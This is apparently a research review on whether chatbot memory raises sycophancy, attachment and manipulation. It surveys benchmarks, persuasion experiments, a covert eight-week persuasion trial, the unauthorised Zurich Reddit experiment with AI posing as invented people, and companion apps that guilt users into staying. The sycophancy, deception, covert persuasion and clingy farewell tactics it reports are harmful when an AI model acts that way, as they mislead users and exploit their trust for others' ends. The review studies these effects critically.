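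The two studies had different results on whether irrelevant conversation makes chatbots agree more. The content of the conversations may explain this, since a run of technical questions could encourage a more exacting style than general chat. The studies also used different models and tests. Conversation length alone does not seem to have a consistent effect.

The two studies also differ on how much a profile matters. In the Meta study, agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Jain and colleagues found much larger increases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and others, probably because of their instruction to personalise and their choice of questions as well as the profile itself. Neither study measures how often commercial chatbots agree with users because of memory. The Meta study used invented people with tidy profiles, whereas real records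 have gaps and mistakes.

### Failure rates on harder tests

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median failure rate of about 97% across 18 models on its tests of sycophancy. This result can't support the claim that memory makes chatbots sycophantic almost all the time.

Each of the test's 200 sycophancy items combines a set of stored memories with a question that should be answered objectively. The researchers found the items with a search program that generated variations on a scenario, tried them on several models and kept developing the ones that produced the worst replies. They then checked the items on other models, and people reviewed them for realism. A test built this way is useful for finding weaknesses but gives little indication of how often they appear in ordinary use.

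The scoring raises the figure further. Each model answered each item three times, and one bad reply was enough to fail the item. If each reply fails independently with probability q, the chance of failing the item is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>3</sup>, so a model that failed 69% of the time on each attempt would fail about 97% of items. A 69% failure rate is still poor, and switching the memories off reduced failures substantially, so memory did contribute. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of items.

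*OP-Bench* more directly compares each model with and without memory. Its 400 sycophancy items cover mistaken facts, one-sided moral judgements and false memories, in which the user refers to something that never appeared in the record. Scores run from 0 (complete sycophancy) to 100 (complete resistance). Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 on facts and 83 on moral judgements. With each of four memory systems, it scored 38 to 44 on facts and 43 to 51 on moral judgements.

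False memories were hard even for chatbots without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 on them with no memory, and between 14 and 17 with it. If Dennis says, "As I told you, my doctor thinks I can stop the tablets", a chatbot with a long record of him may be more likely to accept that he had told it this, even if he hadn't.

Wang and colleagues investigated which part of a personalised system most increases sycophancy. They gave 13 models a profile of ten attributes, passages retrieved from earlier conversations, both or neither. They estimated that the profile lowered resistance to sycophancy by 2.08 points on a five-point scale, and the retrieved conversations by 0.56. A summary of a user may therefore be riskier than the conversations behind it, which agrees with the results for three of Jain and colleagues' five models.

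In these tests the researchers wrote the memories or had a program prepare them. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let AI agents, which can carry out tasks and keep notes, decide what to save. A user made a questionable claim in one session, and the agent answered related questions in a new one. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled preference.

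The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were most likely to repeat even without notes. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save anything, its failures fell to the level of runs with no saved note, which suggests that the notes were partly responsible.

Newer models did better. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol failed in about 13% to 15% of runs, depending on the software around it, while GPT-5.5 failed in 53% to 71%. But a saved note more than doubled the failure rate even in the later generations. Most of the other results here come from models that companies have since replaced, so their exact rates are probably out of date, though the difference between results with and without memory may still hold.

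### What the fixes cost

The simplest fix is to retrieve fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues did this by raising the similarity threshold for retrieval. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory to answer well rose from 20% to 97%, so the system had almost stopped personalising. When a second model chose the relevant memories instead, those failures rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy barely changed. That makes sense, because a model selecting for relevance would keep Dennis's belief about the Great Wall when he asks about it.

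Another approach is to tell the model to use memories only when appropriate. Xiang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the model had the full conversation history, the instruction improved accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where a memory conflicted with the evidence. It also reduced accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personalisation. Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer made things worse on average, and the model tended to commit more firmly to the answer the memory had suggested.

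Better instructions may reduce this drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues used a program to write and refine a prompt that tells the model to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's opinions as facts. This prompt gave a better balance than telling the model to ignore memories by default. The fixes tested in *OP-Bench* involved a similar trade-off. The strongest fix raised the overall OP-Bench score by up to 20% but lowered performance on a separate recall test by up to 8.5%. Gentler fixes preserved recall but raised the score by at most 6.7%.

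Wang and colleagues had models consider whether they needed the personal information before answering. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance to needless personal references from 15.6% to 91%. It was less effective against sycophancy, where GPT-5.4-mini's resistance rose from 20.3% to 48%, compared with 99.5% when it had no personal information. A model can easily leave out the fact that someone is a bus driver, but it has more trouble keeping that person's opinions from influencing its recommendations.

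In tests on one model, Mao and colleagues found that correcting the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but it reduced later failures only from about 37% to 31%. Someone also has to notice that the note is wrong, and the person who holds the mistaken belief is unlikely to.

### From agreement to attachment and manipulation

All these failure rates measure what models write. We can't tell from them whether the extra agreement deepens attachment or makes people easier to manipulate, because that depends on how people respond to it.

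The best evidence on attachment comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,364 American adults either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems with one in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot users to a chatbot that supported their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. The researchers chose topics where support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

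People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than those who used the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring it to friends and family for personal advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice.

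Feeling understood was one of the signs of attachment in the Oxford trial, so these results support a link between sycophancy and attachment. They do not show that memory is involved, because the chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' study kept nothing between sessions and people still felt increasingly understood. The researchers suggest that memory could strengthen the effect but did not test this.

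The effects were also small, at about 0.2 standard deviations for both advice-seeking and social satisfaction. They came from comparing a chatbot instructed to agree with users and one that had a second program remove validation from its replies. A stored profile would probably change agreeableness less than that in most models, so its effect on people through sycophancy alone should be even smaller. The DeepMind trial comes closest to a direct test, and memory did not make its participants feel closer to the chatbot. Perhaps memory did not make that chatbot more agreeable, or five days of extra agreement was too little to matter.

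The link to manipulation is less certain. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. But that advice tended to support what they already thought, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot could have changed their minds. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement increased people's trust in a chatbot that was otherwise not very friendly. Someone who wanted to deceive Dennis could exploit that trust by having a chatbot agree with him about the Great Wall for a month and then recommend a loan, but none of these studies tested this.

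Sycophancy can also mislead people without anyone intending it. A chatbot that confirms Dennis's false beliefs leaves him worse informed, and under the broad definition it may manipulate him if it exploits his wish to be right. But sycophancy mostly reinforces what people already believe. A fraudster or propagandist usually needs to change what people believe or do, which raises the question of whether personal information makes a message more persuasive.

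## How much personal information adds to persuasion

Studies of persuasive chatbots measure two quantities that are easy to confuse. The total effect is how far a conversation shifts people's opinions on average, compared with having no persuasive conversation. The personalisation gain is how much larger that average shift is when the same chatbot has information about the people it talks to.

The claim that remembering users makes chatbots more manipulative depends on how much personal information adds to their persuasiveness. Suppose a chatbot with no record of Dennis raises his support for a new bus lane by 10 points out of 100, and one that has his age, job and politics on record raises it by 10.5. Deleting that record would reduce the effect by only half a point. If the figures were 2 and 10 instead, deleting it would remove most of the effect.

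Many studies make a third comparison, between a chatbot and a human persuader, which measures neither quantity. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 such comparisons from seven studies and found almost no difference on average, though results varied widely. The model had personal information in only one of the 12, which came from a study that seemed to show a large gain.

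### Debating with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers matched each of them with another participant or with GPT-4, then chose a topic and a side at random. Some of the human and GPT-4 opponents also received these six facts, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use them "astutely". The debates lasted about ten minutes, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

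When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than when the opponent was a human with no personal information about them.

A rise in odds is different from a rise in probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so the calculation for an even chance goes like this:

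- Starting odds: 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1
- Odds after an 81.2% rise: 1 × 1.812 = 1.812
- New probability: 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644, or 64.4%

The same rise would turn a 20% chance into about 31%. In the study, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This does not mean that it changed the minds of 64.4% of the people it debated.

The 81.2% increase combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 six personal facts, so it doesn't isolate the gain from personalisation. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9% over the human baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.30). Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, which would turn an even chance into about 60%. But the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so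 the true gain could be zero or very large.

The original paper reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with personal information strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error in *Author Correction* (2026), which changed the figure to P = 0.07. They now urge caution about crediting personalisation for the whole advantage.

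The debate format also makes the result hard to apply to ordinary chatbots. Participants had to defend a side whether or not they believed it. They tended to drift towards that side in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal information. Human opponents did no better with the six facts than without them, though they had only a few minutes to use them. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the facts, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different arguments. With Dennis, for example, it might have brought up the cost of school clothes instead of classroom discipline.

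### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich reported an even larger advantage for AI, but they obtained it by deceiving people. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they used dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to post AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. BGR's *Researchers ran an unauthorized AI experiment on Redditors* (2025) describes the replies as personalised. iAfrica reported that a draft of the findings put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often they led people to mark their view as changed.

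The forum's users had not agreed to take part. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that the bots had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. By the broad definition, comments like these are manipulation because they work partly by deceiving people about who is speaking.

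eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quoted an email in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The university stood by its ethics committee's approval of the study and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that, after Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the researchers would not publish the results and its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

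The reported figure therefore comes from a draft that was never published. Even if it is accurate, we can't tell from it how much the personal information contributed, because it compares AI comments with human ones. The invented identities and the general quality of the AI's arguments could each account for part of the difference.

### A gain of less than half a point

The best estimate of the gain comes from a much larger project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

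The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the first experiment, they gave the model the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In the second, they also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other items, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. For the third method, used in the last two experiments, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model with access to the same information picked the one it predicted would persuade that person most.

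Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average total effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, so personal information accounted for roughly a twentieth of it.

Other changes made far more difference than personalisation. A model instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for one instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. That 2.26-point difference is about five times the gain from personalisation. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's core moral values, which is a kind of tailoring, made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

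Factual claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims. A stateless chatbot can make many dubious claims as easily as one with memory.

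The gain may be small partly because the chatbots without personal information could get some of it from the conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns, so people had plenty of chances to explain their views, and everything they said stayed in the context window. If Dennis objects that a bus lane would slow down deliveries, a chatbot with no record of him can respond to that in its next reply, and having the objection on record would have saved it one question.

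### When tailoring misfires

Personal information can also make a message less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that personalisation only adds options, which suggests that it should never do worse than a generic approach. A perfect persuader would ignore any fact that didn't help, but two experiments from 2026 show that real systems don't always do so.

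Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested short appeals for cancer charities written by GPT-4.5 or by people. Both kinds of writer tailored some appeals to one of 24 types of reader, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw three posts by GPT-4.5 and three by people. In each set, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant and one was tailored to someone who differed from the participant on all four traits. Participants could then divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

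In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts raised about a quarter of a cent more than generic ones. Participants gave 13.7% of their bonus to charities with tailored posts, 11.1% to those with generic posts and 11.0% to those with mismatched posts.

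In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale), but they rated its mismatched posts lower, at 4.55. A chatbot's memory is unlikely to be wrong about four basic traits at once, so mistakes may reduce persuasiveness less in practice. Still, Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT showed that its stored memories do contain mistakes, and someone using them to persuade would have to allow for that.

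Accurate personal information can also fail to make a message more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in the UK an invented story about a city planning a flood barrier, in which experts recommended setting aside money for risks. Participants decided whether to approve the money, then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated. The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral, and whether it explained its points by relating them to the participant's hobbies and job or studies. For example, a bus driver might have read that the explanation would draw on his work, followed by a comparison between flood sensors and traffic reports.

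The neutral assistant that made no personal references reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Referring to the person's background in a neutral tone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and warmth alone weakened it by a similar amount. Combining warmth with personal references reduced confidence about as much as the neutral assistant did, perhaps because such references seem less odd from a friendly assistant. People's decisions did not differ detectably across the four groups, with between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the money changing their minds in each.

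The tailoring in this experiment was rather clumsy. The assistant announced that it was using the person's background, and the comparisons added about 21 words to each answer but no arguments. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this may have diluted the case or made the attempt to persuade more obvious. A chatbot that used the same information without saying so might have been more persuasive. The result is still useful because commercial chatbots often refer to users' backgrounds in this way.

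### Why the results differ

The table compares the four experiments that measured how much personalisation added to persuasion. In all four, the personal information came from a questionnaire rather than from memory built up over earlier conversations.

| Study | What the persuader knew | Gain from knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Odds of agreement up 48.7%, not significant |
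| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion on the issue and reasons for it, sometimes with nine further items | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics and religiosity | None in one experiment; 2.6% of a ten-cent bonus in the other |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or field of study, and hobbies | A loss of about 7 points out of 100 in a neutral tone |

The results conflict less than the headline figures suggest, because Salvi and colleagues' estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 people in each of the two groups compared here, while Hackenburg and colleagues' project had tens of thousands of people. But the studies also differ in four ways that could change the true size of the gain.

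How much personal information adds may depend on its type. Age and gender reveal little about why a person holds an opinion. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to a trait should work only if the trait matters to people, and that personality or moral values may be more useful than demographics. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which GPT-4 addressed the particular conspiracy theory each participant believed, and belief fell by about 21%, with effects lasting at least two months. The study doesn't show how much personalisation contributed because, as Yazan and colleagues point out, every conversation meant to change beliefs was personalised, leaving no generic version for comparison.

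More intimate data might have a larger effect. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it received these signals and 26% when it didn't. With so few participants, the true difference could be much smaller. The chatbot that received the signals was also instructed to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, so those instructions may explain part of the difference.

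The second difference is the quality of the generic message, since a better one leaves less for personal information to add. In the debate study, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so picking the right argument for the listener may have mattered more than in a long conversation full of facts. In an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, also described in the survey, GPT-4 messages tailored with up to nine attributes were on average no more persuasive than a well-written generic one. A weak comparison can also make personalisation seem to help when it doesn't. If Caffier and colleagues had compared tailored posts only with mismatched ones, their first experiment would have seemed to favour personalisation, although generic posts did as well as tailored ones.

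Researchers also measure different outcomes. A message that people rate as persuasive may not change their opinion, and a change of opinion may not affect what they do. In the flood experiment, tailoring affected people's confidence in the experts but did not detectably change their decisions. According to the survey, matching political advertisements to people's personalities produced small gains in how persuasive people found the advertisements.

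The fourth difference is the topic. In the debates, GPT-4 with personal information had a smaller advantage over an uninformed human on subjects where people tend to have strong opinions, and the advantage was no longer significant. That is weak evidence, because each group of topics had only a third of the debates. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) used ten issues from the debate study on which opinions had shifted most. In its experiment with 835 people, texts that GPT-4 tailored to readers' profiles moved opinions no more than neutral texts did. A topic on which opinions shift easily is evidently not enough to make tailoring work. However, people in this experiment read a text instead of having a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages.

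In all these experiments, the researchers also decided what each person would discuss and when, so personal information could affect only how the chatbot made its case. This limitation matters a great deal for memory, because personal information can also help a persuader choose whom to approach and when, as with the psychiatrist's advertisement and Dennis's loan offer. The lender doesn't need a better argument if it knows which week Dennis will be desperate. None of these experiments measured the gain from choosing the right target and moment, and a small gain from tailored wording is weak evidence of how large that gain would be.

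None of these experiments tested months of accumulated conversation either. The DeepMind trial did use real memory, but its chatbot gave advice rather than arguing for a position. Most of the experiments also used models that are now well behind the best available, and a stronger model might make better use of the same personal information.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that people use every day might be able to persuade them without a debate, by making occasional remarks over many weeks. Mitchell and colleagues worry about this kind of slow persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested it with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

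The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, voice and other standard features. Participants used it for four weeks, during which their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was told to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

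Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign shifted it by about one point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

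But lack of exposure explains only part of the result. When the researchers adjusted for how many people had received at least one argument, the estimated effect on those people was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. If small remarks added up, one would also expect the effect to grow over time, but weekly surveys showed no clear growth.

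Mitchell and colleagues were right that covert persuasion is harder to notice. People who had the open conversation were 1.55 standard deviations more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, compared with 0.13 for the stealth group. But the covert approach reduced the effect on opinions by about as much as it reduced suspicion. Even the faint suspicion that remained made people in the stealth group slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend.

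#### Whether the chatbot had memory

The chatbot had only limited memory. The researchers asked participants who already used another AI system to bring a "handoff document" from it, with their instructions, preferences and conversation history, which the platform added to the chatbot's system prompt. This is the only one of these persuasion experiments with anything like accumulated memory. The platform also kept conversation histories, but the paper does not describe any automatic memory that carried new facts from one session into the next.

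The experiment did not vary the chatbot's memory. People in all three groups could bring a handoff document, and the secret instructions did not tell the chatbot to use it when arguing. The experiment therefore measures the total effect of covert persuasion through a familiar assistant but does not estimate how much memory adds. Familiarity may have helped a little. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

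The result makes it less likely that a company could quietly cause a large shift in its users' political views by changing a chatbot's instructions. But it covers only one issue, which Velez and colleagues chose because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. They also kept the instructions mild, and participants knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive material. Participants had only four weeks to come to trust the assistant, while some people may use one for years.

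In an earlier test on the same platform, a hidden slant had a much larger effect, which suggests that covert influence might work better when people are discussing the subject. The researchers paid people to talk about social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to present social media as good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and almost nothing after nine.

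People ask chatbots about their own lives more often than they discuss politics with them. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration. Memory could also help a persuader find openings that a stateless chatbot would miss. If Dennis asks how to get more overtime, a chatbot with a note about his rent arrears could use the question to bring up a loan, since he has already raised the subject of money.

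## How companies, attackers and propagandists could exploit memory

Companies that run chatbots may want users to stay longer, pay more or see more advertisements. Attackers may want to steal from users or slant the advice they get, and propagandists want to change what people believe. All three could use what a chatbot remembers. The evidence is strongest for companies, although the manipulation that researchers have documented most thoroughly does not require memory.

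### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections, and in over half of the longest conversations. A company that earns money from time spent in its app has a reason to respond to a goodbye, because it shows that the user is about to leave.

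The researchers tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. A chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, claim to be hurt, demand an answer, pretend to hold the user back physically, or ignore the goodbye.

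Five of the six apps did this, at rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. News reports usually quote the average for those five, 37%. The sixth, Flourish, never did it. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and its record suggests that other companies could avoid these replies too. The audit can't show whether anyone at the other five companies intended them. Character.ai's users, for example, write its characters and may be responsible for some of the clinginess.

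To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot called Jessie, then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Example | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 |
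| Hint at something missed | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demand for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claim to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers only to the number of messages people sent after the hint. The same hint kept people in the conversation about six times as long, or 82 extra seconds. In 250 conversations where people had answered one of the tactics, about three-quarters said again that they were leaving. The researchers had also told all participants when to say goodbye, so the experiment did not capture people who had decided to leave on their own.

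People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment: the hint made them curious, some of the other tactics made them angry enough to argue, and many people were just being polite. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the company behind it. The claim to be hurt and the physical restraint made them more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think it deserved a lawsuit. The hint had none of these effects, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company could therefore use the hint, the most effective tactic, with the least risk to its reputation. Users have some defence, because people who sense an intent to manipulate them become less likely to stay out of curiosity, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

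None of this required memory. The audit used new accounts or fresh conversations so that nothing would carry over. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. One line from the apps, "I exist solely for you, remember?", even refers to a past that did not exist.

Memory might still make such tactics stronger. Guilt did not explain any of the effects on Jessie's users, perhaps because people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago. Dennis might feel guilty about leaving a chatbot he has talked to every night for two years. A chatbot that remembered him could also say, "Before you go, I've been thinking about your operation," which would be harder to ignore than a vague "one more thing". De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen the tactics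 that rely on guilt, but they did not test this.

### Deceptive patterns that exploit relationships

Pressuring a departing user to stay is one example of a relationship-based deceptive pattern. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, uses the term for designs that exploit people's urge to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. Older deceptive designs exploit other habits, as when a countdown timer on a shopping site takes advantage of people's tendency to overvalue whatever is scarce.

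The paper describes seven patterns, with examples from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's own conversations with Character.ai personas.

| Pattern | Example | How it could make money |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting | Accusing a user of not "really" loving it | Arguments use up the free messages |
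| Isolating | Offering a plan to get the user's parents out of town | A user with nobody else will pay for access |
| Manufacturing intimacy | Treating a mundane remark as a brave confession | Subscriptions, and personal data for advertisers |
| Endless coaxing | Offering yet more ways to cook potatoes | More advertisements seen, more limits reached |
| Soliciting care | "Please don't forget me" | Sales of virtual gifts |
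| Excessive validation | Recasting a habit of giving up as wisdom | Flattered users renew |
| Gaslighting | Making a user doubt the need for prescribed medication | Users who distrust themselves rely on the chatbot |

These examples show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is. People in the romantic relationships chose which chats to share, and the researcher using Character.ai was looking for harmful behaviour. Most entries in the last column are the paper's reasoning about incentives. The baiting entry has more evidence, because users reported that arguments with their companion used up the free limit, after which they were told to pay. The gaslighting label also seems doubtful. In the medication example, the user had said they disliked taking the pills, and the chatbot told them what they wanted to hear, which is closer to sycophancy.

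A stateless chatbot could use all of these patterns within a single session, but memory would matter more for choosing among them. Hiniker and colleagues predict that companies will tailor the patterns to each user's weaknesses, provoking people with short tempers into arguments and appealing to the sympathy of kind ones. To do that with Dennis, a chatbot would need some record of how he had reacted before. The prediction is plausible because a system that learns from what keeps people talking could start tailoring the patterns without anyone planning it, but the paper has no example of a chatbot doing this.

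### The fake friend dilemma

A company can also profit from a user's trust without making its chatbot clingy. In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Jacob Erickson (2026), a researcher at Vassar College, defines the dilemma as a situation in which users trust an AI agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own. Erickson lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the harms.

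The idea, like the broad definition of manipulation, does not depend on intent. It applies whenever Dennis takes a reply as a friend's advice but something other than his interests shaped it.

*Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) first illustrated the problem with an imaginary user who tells ChatGPT about symptoms of depression. The replies recommend a "refreshing Pepsi", then an antidepressant, then vodka. In a version that relies on memory, the chatbot mentions the user's "favorite soft drink, Pepsi". Erickson wrote prompts to produce these replies and did not claim that ChatGPT gave them to real users.

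The memory example is the mildest of the set, but the user has no way to judge it. If ChatGPT has learned that someone likes Pepsi and then mentions it, the user can't tell whether the mention is ordinary personalisation or a paid placement. A recommendation for vodka in a conversation about depression looks wrong whether or not an advertiser paid for it. Personal details can also put people off, and Erickson cites research in which advertisements that seemed to invade people's privacy turned them against the brand.

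Tech Policy Press' *Advertising Is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* argues that companies are in a "race for context" because a chatbot has to know people's goals and psychological tendencies to be really useful, and that the same knowledge would serve a con artist. A good doctor also knows things that a con artist could use, so the danger depends on who pays for the chatbot's advice and whether the user can find out.

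### Advertising based on chats

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries.

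An advertiser supplies text, a picture and a link, and can add "context hints". OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics* explains that these hints describe the conversations, topics or keywords where the product may be relevant. OpenAI's system compares this material with the user's current conversation. If the user has personalisation switched on, the system can also draw on past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. The system weighs relevance against each advertiser's bid, then places the winning advertisement below ChatGPT's reply with a label.

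OpenAI's arrangement differs from the one Erickson imagined. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertising runs on separate systems from the model that writes the replies, and that advertisers cannot alter those replies. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, but never a user's chats, memories or name.

OpenAI also sets limits on who sees advertisements and where:

- They appear only on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan.
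- OpenAI does not show them to people who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be.
- They do not appear in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update memory.
- They do not appear near sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics, and OpenAI does not accept political advertising.
- Personalised advertisements were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

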